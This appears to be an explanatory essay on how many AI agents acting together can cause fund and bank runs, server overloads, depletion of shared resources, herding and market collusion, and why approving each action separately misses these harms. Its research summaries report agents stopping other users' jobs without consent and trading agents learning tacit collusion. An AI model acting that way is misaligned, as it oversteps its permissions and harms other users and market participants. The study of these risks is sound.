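Per-action approval could stop some of these redemptions. At a θ of 0.8, an agent that stays earns 1.05 on average even if the other 29 all redeem, so redeeming for 1 is a mistake whatever they do. A reviewer who knew the fund's rules could refuse every such request without looking at the other agents. When θ is between 0.5 and 0.76, the reviewer can't judge requests this way, because the right decision depends on how many other agents redeem.

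### Why the language models split

The language models handled default risk well because they compared average payoffs instead of learning from individual failures. They also calculated the tipping points almost perfectly. At a θ of 0.7, for instance, staying stops being worthwhile once 27 others redeem, and the models' written reasoning included that figure.

The agents disagreed about what the others would do. At a θ of 0.55, some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for the group. Others redeemed because they expected everyone to play safe, treated each choice as equally likely or prepared for the worst. All 30 had received the same instructions, and the economists had set the model's randomness to its minimum. The economists think tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to switch the model from one reasonable line of thought to another.

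A partial exit is less dramatic than a run but still does some harm. If 15 agents redeem at a θ of 0.55, those who stay receive 0.98, slightly less than the 1 they could have received by redeeming. A reviewer who read each agent's reasoning would find sound arithmetic and a defensible guess about what the others would do, and would probably approve both the choice to redeem and the choice to stay.

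To test Goldstein and Pauzner's idea, the economists then hid the true value of θ and gave each agent a private estimate that could be off by up to 0.05. The theoretical threshold for this fund is about 0.57. In the round they analysed at a θ of 0.55, all 30 language models now reasoned the same way, expecting the others to redeem below some threshold. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

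*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the economists' shorter account for the ECB, presents private signals as a possible remedy for the language models' lack of coordination. These signals make the group more predictable but don't prevent runs. At a θ of 0.51, every estimate would be below the threshold, so agents following the theory would all redeem, even though they would all do slightly better if everyone stayed.

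The same account calls Q-learning agents "unresponsive" to private signals, but the working paper's results are more mixed. Without default risk, imprecise signals made these agents redeem more often than theory predicts, but the group settled into a lasting mix of redeeming and staying. Small differences in what the agents knew kept them from all leaving together.

### Limits of the experiments

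The language-model results come from one model, with three repetitions of each test. The agents made a single decision, knew the exact payoff formula and could not see anyone else leave. Real investors watch withdrawals as they happen and can change their minds. The economists did not mix the two kinds of agent in one fund. Sophia Kazinnik, one of the economists, lists mixed groups, connected funds, redemption fees and gates (limits on withdrawals) as work still to do in a Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview, *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025).

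When the economists removed every mention of a fund and called the choices A and B, fewer language models made the choice equivalent to redeeming. The economists suspect that mentioning money triggers caution that the models learned in training. The Q-learning agents are simpler than most commercial trading programs, and a developer who saw one redeem at a θ of 0.8 could change how it learns. The experiment shows one way that trained agents can fail together, but it can't show how often firms would use such agents.

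Repeated decisions seem to make language models much less stable. Fu and colleagues gave 15 agents deposits in a simulated bank and let them choose whether to withdraw in each of 12 rounds. The bank could survive if enough of them left their money in. Before each decision, the agents saw the bank's overall condition in the previous round but not what any other agent had done. In the 35 runs without any special arrangement, which covered seven models, the bank failed 77 percent of the time, and with four of the models it failed every time.

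Part of that failure rate may come from the method. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to draw the agent's action at random. An agent that reports only a 10 percent probability in every round still has a 72 percent chance of withdrawing at some point. Failures fell to 26 percent when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before leaving. Fu and colleagues found that commitments worked best when many agents made them early, before withdrawals began to prompt further withdrawals.

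### Barr's warning and consent checks

On November 16, 2026, Federal Reserve governor Barr warned of AI-driven runs in the speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said agents might notice differences in interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. Charles's *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (2026) adds that he thought such a run could happen in minutes. No bank has reported a run caused by agents.

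Barr also said that large banks have already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts, and that the banks could not always verify who had sent an agent or whether the customer had agreed to what it was doing. He called for checks that the customer has consented to the specific action, according to a Chinese-language report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). He also wanted technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values.

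A consent check is a good defence against an agent that exceeds its instructions. If a customer asks an agent to pay the electricity bill and it tries to move $40,000 to another bank, the check should block the transfer. If a faulty or hijacked program tried to empty 1,000 accounts, blocking those transfers could even prevent a run, because the losses might have frightened other depositors into withdrawing their money.

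Approving each transfer separately does nothing to stop a run that the customers want. Suppose 10,000 customers with $50,000 each have told their agents to move the money if the bank looks unsafe. Bad news arrives, and every agent requests a transfer. For each request, the bank confirms that the agent is genuine, that the account is the customer's, and that the customer agreed to this transfer to this destination. All 10,000 requests correctly pass, and $500 million leaves, because a run can happen even when every transfer is authorized.

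A stricter check could require every customer to confirm at the time of the transfer, regardless of standing instructions. Some would be asleep or in a meeting, so the run might take hours instead of minutes, which could give regulators time to act. But the customers who answered would have good reason to say yes. Silicon Valley Bank's customers decided for themselves to withdraw their money, and this did not slow the run enough to save the bank.

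The technical limits could do more, depending on what they restrict. If agents could move at most 10 percent of each account per day, they could withdraw at most a tenth of the bank's deposits daily. Like the fixed quotas in the pool example, this cap would also block harmless transfers on quiet days, such as a down payment on a house. Frightened customers could still log in and move the rest of their money themselves.

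### The sceptics' reply

In *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, the investment firm Apollo suggests that assistants such as Meta's Muse could soon move household cash automatically from checking accounts that pay an average of 0.1 percent into ones that pay 3.3 to 5 percent. Six weeks before Barr spoke, Crosman (2026) reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that sceptics of Apollo's claim expected technical hurdles and depositors' inertia to keep agents from moving all consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon.

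Agents face technical obstacles to moving money. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reports that banks built their fraud and identity controls for human customers, not for software acting in their place. By late October, US banks were also limiting agents' access to accounts, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026), and agents without access can't make withdrawals. But these obstacles may not last, since customers who want to use agents can move to a bank that allows them.

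Customer inertia is a weaker defence because agents may remove it. Someone with $10,000 in a checking account earns $10 a year at 0.1 percent and could earn at least $330 elsewhere, yet many people never get around to switching. An agent needs permission only once and can then check interest rates every day. In *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, Mukherjee (2026) argues that banks can no longer profit from customers' inertia. In *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, Vigna (2026) thinks Apollo's prediction may be slightly premature.

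Moving cash to earn more interest is also different from a run. A customer who leaves for a better rate doesn't need to leave before others do, and the bank can respond by raising its own rate. The outflow becomes dangerous if the bank has to sell assets at a loss to cover it, because the remaining customers then have a reason to hurry. Deposit insurance removes most of that reason for ordinary households, whose balances are usually below the limit. Companies with millions in uninsured deposits have much more to lose, and they drove the run on Silicon Valley Bank. The inertia of household savers is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a company's agent would move its money.

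## Overload and depletion of shared resources

The argument about separate approvals also applies outside finance, where agents can harm a shared resource in two ways. They can overload a server by sending more requests at once than it can handle, although its capacity is free again once they stop. They can also deplete a stock, such as the fish in a lake or a laboratory's monthly computing budget, where each agent's use leaves less for the others. This happens when they use the stock faster than it is replenished.

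### How retries keep a system down

Most software resends a request that fails. This is usually the right response, because many faults last only a moment. But when many programs retry at once, their requests can keep a system down after the original fault has gone. Engineers call this a retry storm.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task briefly cuts its capacity to 600, some requests time out, and the senders' retries push the load up to 1,400. When the task ends, capacity returns to 1,000 but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and senders keep retrying. If the server works through a queue in order, it may answer even fewer than 1,000 requests a second in time, because it spends capacity on requests whose senders have already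 given up.

Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, introduced a general framework for such breakdowns, which they call metastable failures. In each, a trigger, such as the background task, starts a feedback loop, such as the retries, that continues without the trigger, so repairing the original fault is not enough to end the failure. Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

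Huang and colleagues prove that a system always recovers once the trigger is gone if its normal load is below C / w, where C is its normal capacity and w is the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply its load. A program that retries at most twice sends at most three requests instead of one, so w is 3, and a server with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second is safe below about 333. If programs may retry forever, no load is safe. The limit is also lower if the overload reduces the server's capacity, for instance because a long queue fills its memory.

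Retries multiply when several layers of software each make them. Suppose an agent calls a website, the website calls an account service, and the account service calls a database. If the database fails and each of the three callers tries four times, one request from the agent can become up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. A database that can handle 1,000 requests a second is then safe only if agents send fewer than about 16 a second. If the agent also restarts its whole task, up to four times in all, the maximum rises to 256. Per-action approval would do little about this, because a reviewer would see only an agent repeating a harmless request that had failed, not the retries by the website and the account service.

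Operators could avoid the danger by keeping their systems lightly loaded, but that is expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90 percent of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database, which times out, so no answers come back to refill the cache. To be safe without the cache, the operator would need a database with ten times the capacity.

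To find out how common metastable failures are, the researchers read hundreds of public incident reports. They studied 22 such failures at 11 organizations, and retries sustained more than half of them. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and the longest lasted about three days. At least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, were metastable. Many reports lacked detail, so the classification involved some guesswork. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, calls metastable failures rare and credits existing safeguards with preventing or limiting the vast majority of failures. Both accounts can be right, since most faults never become outages, and the few that get past the safeguards tend to be severe.

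### The AWS outage of October 20, 2025

A later AWS outage began as a software fault and continued as congestion. The times in the table come from AWS's public account of the outage (2025).

| Pacific time | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Connections to the database DynamoDB | A software fault deleted its internet addresses |
| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Starting new servers | Congestion in the program that manages physical servers |
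| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | Network connections for new servers | A backlog of delayed updates |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some load balancers, which divide traffic among servers | Health checks failed on servers still waiting for those updates |

The software fault involved two copies of a program that updates DynamoDB's addresses. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into long delays. During those delays, the other copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the clean-up deleted the old plan, leaving no addresses. The slow copy's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the copy acted on it. Two checkers that read a shared counter at the same instant can fail in the same way.

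Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the outage lasted almost 12 more hours. AWS's management program has to hold a lease, a registration it regularly renews, on each physical server before customers can start anything new there. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the program tried to renew them all, the work took so long that leases timed out before it could finish, and it queued more attempts. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". AWS had no established recovery procedure, and at 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines to clear the queues.

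The load balancers had a related problem. They removed servers that failed health checks, which is sensible when one server is faulty. But many of the removed servers were healthy, and losing them left some customers with too little capacity. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed checks.

Amazon's own programs caused the congestion, and AWS needed each lease they tried to renew. The outage is good evidence that repeated requests can keep a system down even when each one is sensible, but it doesn't show how AI agents behave.

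### Engineering remedies

With randomized backoff, a program waits for a partly random time before it retries, and the wait usually grows after each failure. If 1,000 programs lose their connection at the same moment and retry exactly one second later, the server receives 1,000 requests at once. If each program instead picks a random moment in the next ten seconds, the server receives about 100 requests a second. Backoff spreads retries out but doesn't limit their number, so it works best when the fault is short.

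A retry budget caps retries as a share of ordinary traffic. If each of the three layers in the earlier example may add at most 10 percent, together they can multiply the load by 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33, instead of 64. The database is then safe up to about 750 requests a second. Each program can keep to its budget without knowing what the others are doing, so separate rules can prevent this systemic harm, though not an overload caused by too many first requests.

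Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the server can complete the rest. Operators used it in more than half of the incidents Huang and colleagues studied. But they found it hard to know how much to refuse without understanding the feedback loop, and this prolonged outages. Operators also have to choose whose requests to refuse. During the October outage, AWS held back background jobs on one of its services so that it could answer requests that needed an immediate reply.

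Admission control limits how much new work a system accepts, ideally before it is overloaded. AWS plans to limit incoming work based on the queue length in its system for distributing network updates. The shared counter in the pool example is another form of admission control. Load shedding and admission control take the total load into account, so they can stop an overload that per-action approval would allow.

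When a control covers all users, a mistake in it can affect all of them. On April 9, 2026, according to GitHub's incident report, a bug applied a rate limit to all users of its Copilot coding agent instead of only the installation that had triggered it. The error delayed about 84 percent of requests for new agent sessions, and waits reached 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026) describes a similar mistake on August 5, when a protective limit that was too broad delayed every new job for 52 minutes.

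### Agent traffic at GitHub

GitHub says coding agents are the main reason it needs so much more capacity. In *An update on GitHub availability* (2026), Fedorov dates the sharp rise in their use to the second half of December 2025. An agent that opens a single pull request, which is a proposal to merge changed code, can put load on storage, search, notifications, automated tests and several databases at once.

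GitHub's availability report for August 2026 describes several overloads that month. On August 6, a routine software update briefly took some machines out of service, and the rest were too close to their limits to take over their work. As the system recovered, a bug assigned cancelled jobs to the machines that run automated builds. These machines kept retrying the cancelled jobs instead of starting valid ones, and the backlog grew. The incident lasted nearly 11 hours.

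In the August 17 outage, the retry storm outlasted the original overload. Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code* reports that most services were working normally by 4:36 p.m. UTC, after engineers shut down the overloaded load balancers. The service that issues Copilot's access tokens did not fully recover until 9:02 p.m.

The incident of August 26 is the closest to a pure overload. A burst of events at the daily peak pushed a shared database past what GitHub calls its tipping point. GitHub had no automatic control to slow incoming work when the database showed signs of stress, so engineers set limits by hand, at first slightly too high to protect the database, and then raised them gradually as it recovered. GitHub now plans to automate these limits.

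None of these reports states what share of the traffic came from agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI load breaks GitHub* also asks why the agents' traffic broke GitHub and not other vendors. GitHub's own report partly answers this by acknowledging that shared infrastructure had not kept up with growth. Agents may have supplied much of the extra load, but GitHub's spare capacity determined whether that load caused an outage. On August 17, attackers were also scraping GitHub's download servers, which slowed the recovery. A good checker might have refused their requests.

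### A fictional cascade between clouds

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a column on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, imagines a much larger overload in July 2028. A bug takes down a major internet provider, and companies' AI agents automatically rent servers from other clouds. Agents at those clouds mistake the rush for a cyberattack, so they lock out new customers and slow down existing ones. Companies switch to their own servers, and the jump in electricity demand leads power companies' agents to order blackouts. Self-driving cars lose their connections and block the streets, while small investors' agents throw the stock market into chaos.

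The column presents this as fiction, and some of its steps are more plausible than others. The rush to other clouds illustrates the problem with separate approvals well. Suppose three clouds each run 100 units of work and have capacity for 120. If one fails, its customers' agents ask the other two for 100 units, but only 40 are free. Each company is right to want a backup, so a reviewer who saw only that company's request would approve it. The size of the rush is limited, however, because a company can move within minutes only if it already keeps copies of its data and software at the second cloud.

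The next step happens only if the other clouds make a mistake. They could accept 40 units and refuse 60, much as AWS returned "insufficient capacity" errors in October 2025. The refused companies would stay offline, but existing customers would keep working and the cascade would largely stop. In the story, it continues because the clouds also slow down customers they still have room for.

Blackouts are harder to explain. If 10,000 companies each switched on 20 kilowatts of servers, demand would rise by 200 megawatts. That is about a fifth of the output of a large power plant, and grid operators normally keep enough in reserve to cover the sudden loss of such a plant. To cause a blackout, the extra demand would have to be much larger or concentrated where power lines were already near their limit. The stranded cars result from a shared dependence on the cloud, not from the combined effect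 of many harmless actions, and their makers could fix this by designing the cars to drive safely without a connection.

### The commons problem

Depletion causes harm more slowly than overload. In a commons problem, many people can draw on the same stock, and each keeps everything they take but bears only part of the resulting loss. The rest is an externality that falls on the others, so each user has a reason to take more than is good for the group.

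*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tests whether language models can avoid depleting a shared resource. In one version of its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If every agent catches 10 tons, the lake is full again the next month, and the group can catch 600 tons in a year. If every agent tries to catch 12, the stock falls to 80 tons the next month and 40 the month after, and the agents empty the lake in the third month with a total catch of 160 tons. One agent's catch of 12 tons would do no harm if no one else fished that month, because the remaining 88 tons would refill the lake.

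Most of the models failed to sustain the shared resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents cooperated better when they could talk to one another. They also did significantly better when they were told in the prompt that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount.

The prompt's success is some evidence that language models act on such a test. But the researchers had worked out the safe amount for a group of five and included it in the prompt, whereas agents that share a public service usually don't know how large their group is. The models are also more than two years old, so their failure rate is weak evidence about current ones.

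### Separate agents for separate users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used newer models and more practical tasks. It compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The users' requests compete for something they share, but a reasonable compromise exists. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each setting. By default, it ran each scenario 20 times for each arrangement.

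In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. In the second setting, four programmers want their code tested and merged before a release deadline, but the one or two machines that run the tests cannot test everything in time. In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which must move a routine patient's appointment to fit each of them in. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip in which one person has made a special request.

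The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The budget and merge queue scores are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic scores are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the routine patient got a new one.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can send messages |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% |
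| Clinic | 84% | 71% |

In the personal assistant setting, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. Separate agents that could not communicate did far worse with the token budget, where Opus 5 reached 7 percent of the best value.

The token budget is the clearest case of depletion, but overuse was not the only problem, because many agents in larger teams never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Lower scores in larger teams were also strongly associated with using tokens on jobs that were never finished. For example, suppose four jobs need 50 tokens each and the budget is 100. If all four start and use tokens at the same rate, each gets 25 and none is finished, whereas a coordinator could finish two. A reviewer would have no reason to refuse any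 of the four jobs and could not make an idle agent start work.

The GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Per-action approval could block this interference, since Anthropic's default rules already cover jobs that an agent did not create. But runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so blocking it might protect individual users but make the group's result worse. An AI judge decided whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human ones.

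When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader agent to direct the others and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight agents did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. At the merge queue, a leader that announced the release manager's priorities and dropped the least important change raised the team's score to 97 percent. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they had the priorities.

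The clinic results have less to do with competition for a shared resource. Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine one, even when they had all the facts. The team's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent when the agents were instructed to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers. The coordinator succeeded 84.3 percent of the time without those instructions. Messages between agents did not always help. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams that relied only on the clinic's shared notes and calendar succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for teams that could also send messages.

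In the personal assistant setting, agents often placed the group's order too early. Across four models, the special request had been sent to the ordering agent in at least 94 percent of completed runs, but that agent had received it in time in only 47 to 67 percent. The researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. With the check, 73 percent of Opus 5's failed cases succeeded, compared with 45.5 percent when they were rerun without it. The check approves or refuses a single action, but it goes beyond per-action approval because its decision depends on what the other agents have sent.

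## How alike AI agents act

The danger in the pool example depends on how strongly the agents tend to be busy in the same hours. Correlation measures this tendency. Two agents have a correlation of 1 if their activity rises and falls together in exact proportion, and 0 if they show no such tendency.

### Why even a small correlation matters

Suppose each of N agents takes an action of varying size, such as buying or selling some amount of a bond. Let v be the variance of one agent's action, which is its average squared distance from that agent's mean, and let r be the correlation between any two agents. The variance of the average action is then

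v × (1 − r) / N + v × r

The formula comes from adding every agent's variance and the covariance of every pair, then dividing by N². Each covariance equals r × v. With 1,000 agents, there are 1,000 variances but 999,000 covariances (counting each pair twice), so the covariances make up most of the sum unless r is close to zero. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls the second term a floor, because adding more agents cannot bring the variance below it.

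The table shows the result for 1,000 agents when v is 1.

| Correlation | Variance of the average | Standard deviation (typical swing) | Number of independent agents with the same swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 0.301 | 0.55 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the differences between 1,000 agents cancel out no better than those between three or four independent ones.

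In the pool, each agent requested 100 units in 5 percent of hours, and 101 requests were enough for an overload. If each agent instead follows a common signal 55 percent of the time and otherwise decides for itself, the correlation between agents is about 0.3. In the one hour in 20 when the signal is "request", about 570 agents request units. In other hours, about 23 do. The average is still 50, but the pool now overloads in one hour in 20, compared with less than one in a billion when the agents were independent. If agents followed the signal only 10 percent of the time, the correlation would be 0.01, but about 145 agents would still request units when the signal was "request". In all three cases, a reviewer reading one agent's record would see requests for 100 units in 5 percent of hours.

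How often the pool fails depends on the distribution of requests as well as the correlation. If the number of requests followed a bell curve instead, a correlation of 0.01 would cause an overload in 1 to 2 percent of hours.

### Where the likeness comes from

Agents that run on the same model share its habits, including its mistakes. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) reversed the usual signal colours in one test, so that red meant an asset was probably valuable and green meant it was probably worthless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade in every decision, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet traded much as before. But agents that share a model do not always act alike. In the European Central Bank's fund experiments, the 30 copies of one model split between redeeming and staying.

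Models from different companies can also be alike, perhaps because the companies train them on much of the same text. Ross and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which found about 60 percent agreement on incorrect answers. They also cite work by Goel and others showing that this agreement increases as models become more capable. A language model used for per-action approval may therefore approve an agent's mistake for the same reason the agent made it.

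Reading the same news can also make agents act alike. *Fin-Bias* (2026) asked models to rate investments after reading reports with or without the analyst's own rating. Nearly all the models agreed more with the analyst when the rating was included, and many averaged above 90 percent on the measure of agreement. Some agreement is reasonable, since the model and the analyst have the same facts. But thousands of agents that read the same rating would also share its errors.

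A shared risk rule makes agents act alike even when they disagree about the market. The 100 funds in the fire-sale example had to sell regardless of what their managers believed, so a shared selling rule can matter more than shared views. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, agents started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at about the same time. This was the main reason they acted alike that did not depend on the model.

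Agents can also learn to coordinate by reacting to one another in the same market, without any messages between them.

Using a mix of models removes only part of the similarity between agents. Suppose 30 percent of the variance in agents' trades comes from the model, 20 percent from news and limits that all agents share, and 50 percent from each agent's own random variation. Two agents on the same model then have a correlation of 0.5, and two on different models have a correlation of 0.2. If the population is split equally among ten models, the average correlation is about 0.23, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.2.

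### More capable models agree more

That calculation assumes that different models share only the news and the limits. To test how alike models are, Ross and colleagues gave seven of them the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the asset's true value relative to its price, the recent trend, the size of price swings and analysts' views. Buying an underpriced asset is the right response, so the researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained. They then compared the remainder across all 21 pairs of models.

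Trades were more correlated between more capable models, on both of the general capability scores the researchers used. Having the same developer made no significant difference. However many models were added, the variance of the group's average would not fall below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. That implies a correlation of just under 0.5, so even a very large group would be only about as steady as two independent models.

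The result is based on only seven models, each of which appears in six of the 21 pairs. The researchers also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes random variation and probably makes the models look more alike than their individual trades would. The floor depends on v as well as r, as the researchers acknowledge. If correlation rose from 0.3 to 0.5 but better reasoning cut the variance by 40 percent, the floor would not change. The pair comparison measures only correlation, so it does not show that better models always raise the floor.

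### Do agents follow the crowd?

Herding is a narrower kind of similarity, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. Hansen and Lee tested it by repeating an experiment that two economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Eight traders take turns choosing whether to buy an asset worth either 0 or 100, sell it or do nothing. Each trader can see the earlier trades and has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time.

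In the first version, the price already reflects the information in those trades, so traders should always follow their own signal. In the second, the price reacts too slowly, so copying the crowd is sometimes profitable. The table compares the professionals with the average of four language models.

| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, first version | 46% | 61% |
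| Followed their own signal, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Ignored their own signal and made the same trade regardless | About 20% | 0% to 9% |

The models' independence was partly a mistake. In one session, four sales had pushed the price down from 50 to 15.52, and an agent with a bad signal bought anyway. It reasoned that even with a bad signal, the asset had a 30 percent chance of being worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30. It did not consider what the earlier sellers had probably known.

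Hansen and Lee then added guidance to the prompt about when herding was the best choice. In the second version, models given this guidance herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. Telling agents to act like professional traders who maximize their firm's profits barely changed their behavior. Still, a trading firm that tunes its agents for profit would have a good reason to teach them when to follow the crowd.

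A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents, running on 13 models, choose from 48 newly written songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents had no information about the others, and some could see how many recommendations each song already had.

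Seeing the counts changed the results for every model. The researchers measured how much the final shares of recommendations differed from those of agents that chose independently. When the titles were in random order, the average difference was about nine times as large as in a 2006 experiment with people, and when they were sorted by popularity, it was about four times as large. For all 13 models, when titles were sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. In 15 of 16 groups of people, popularity moved back towards the songs' independent appeal as the experiment went on, but the models showed no consistent correction.

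The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to real recordings and chose which to download, while the models only read lyrics. With sorted titles, GPT-5 came close to the human result, but the small model Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. More capable models generally herded less, though the link was weaker when the titles were in random order.

The tasks may explain much of the difference from Hansen and Lee's results. Their agents had a signal of known accuracy and could calculate what the asset was worth. A song has no correct value, so its popularity is one of the few clues available. Many decisions in a real market fall between these two cases.

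*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) adds weaker evidence from a simulated stock market. Agents with a stated inclination to herd switched to the majority's trading style significantly sooner than neutral agents in only one of the four models, Qwen (p = 0.04). Four such tests have about a 19 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck.

Hashemi and colleagues found that capable models herd less, while Ross and colleagues found that these models' trades are more correlated. The two findings are compatible. Two agents that never see each other's trades can still buy at the same moment because they read the same report and reason in the same way. Neither per-action approval nor a test for herding would detect this.

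### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Agents that act alike can make a market calmer if they are right. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment in which human traders often create bubbles. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5 percent interest. The average dividend is 0.7, so the share is worth 0.7 / 0.05, or 14. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14.

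In 19 markets of human traders, the average price was typically about 21 away from that value. In markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the typical gap was less than 1. The models' trading strategies were also less varied than people's. Markets of Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 formed bubbles, but much smaller ones than people produced.

In markets where every trader was a copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agents shared a mistake, and prices fell well below the asset's value of 14 before recovering. Any trader who had worked out that value should have been glad to buy. Mixing models helped only some of the time. In three markets with four copies of each of six models, prices stayed close to 14 in two and formed a noticeable bubble in the third.

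These models are now old, and the exercise has a textbook answer. Ross and colleagues used somewhat newer models and also tested what happens when agents have false information. Their simulated market had one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language-model agents traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. As the researchers replaced noise traders with agents, the price followed the true value more closely.

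They then added eight pieces of false market commentary to every agent's prompt in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The price now moved further from the true value as the number of agents increased. In markets with only language-model agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Depending on the model, only 42 to 68 percent of orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with all of them when the commentary was harmless.

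A reviewer who had read the same commentary would probably have approved the bad orders. A reviewer with a reliable independent estimate of the asset's value could have refused many of them, because the orders were mistakes even when judged one at a time. This makes the false-news market an easier case for per-action approval than the pool, where every request was sensible. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tests whether models follow bad instructions. The researchers describe the market as simplified and leave open whether the same effects occur elsewhere.

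### Coordination without communication

Reinforcement-learning agents can learn to act together even if nobody designed them to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) found that such agents can earn profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. The agents are speculators with private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on that information, the price adjusts quickly and they make little money, so they would all earn more by trading less aggressively.

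*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways trading agents learn to collude. When there is little random trading, the agents learn that trading too heavily pushes the price past a threshold, after which the others trade heavily too and everyone's profits fall. When there is a lot of random trading, a few bad experiences put the agents off heavy trading, much as failed projects put the Q-learning investors off staying in the fund. At intermediate levels of random trading, the agents did not collude. Both kinds of collusion reduce liquidity and make prices less informative.

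In a later study, the same three economists used algorithms that could plan ahead and added trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Suppose good news raises a share's worth from $100 to $105. The speculators buy until the price reaches $108, trend followers then push it to $112, and the speculators sell to them before the price returns to $105. Here the agents make prices less stable, and the trend followers lose money.

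*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles to sustaining such a scheme. Each speculator is tempted to abandon the plan once a bubble is large, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish a speculator that abandons it. In the simulations, the planning agents overcame both obstacles when there was enough trend-following.

AI trading agents can collude tacitly even though each order looks like an ordinary purchase or sale. Regulators usually look for evidence of communication or intent, and here they would find none. Using different models might not help, since the coordination comes from learning in the same market.

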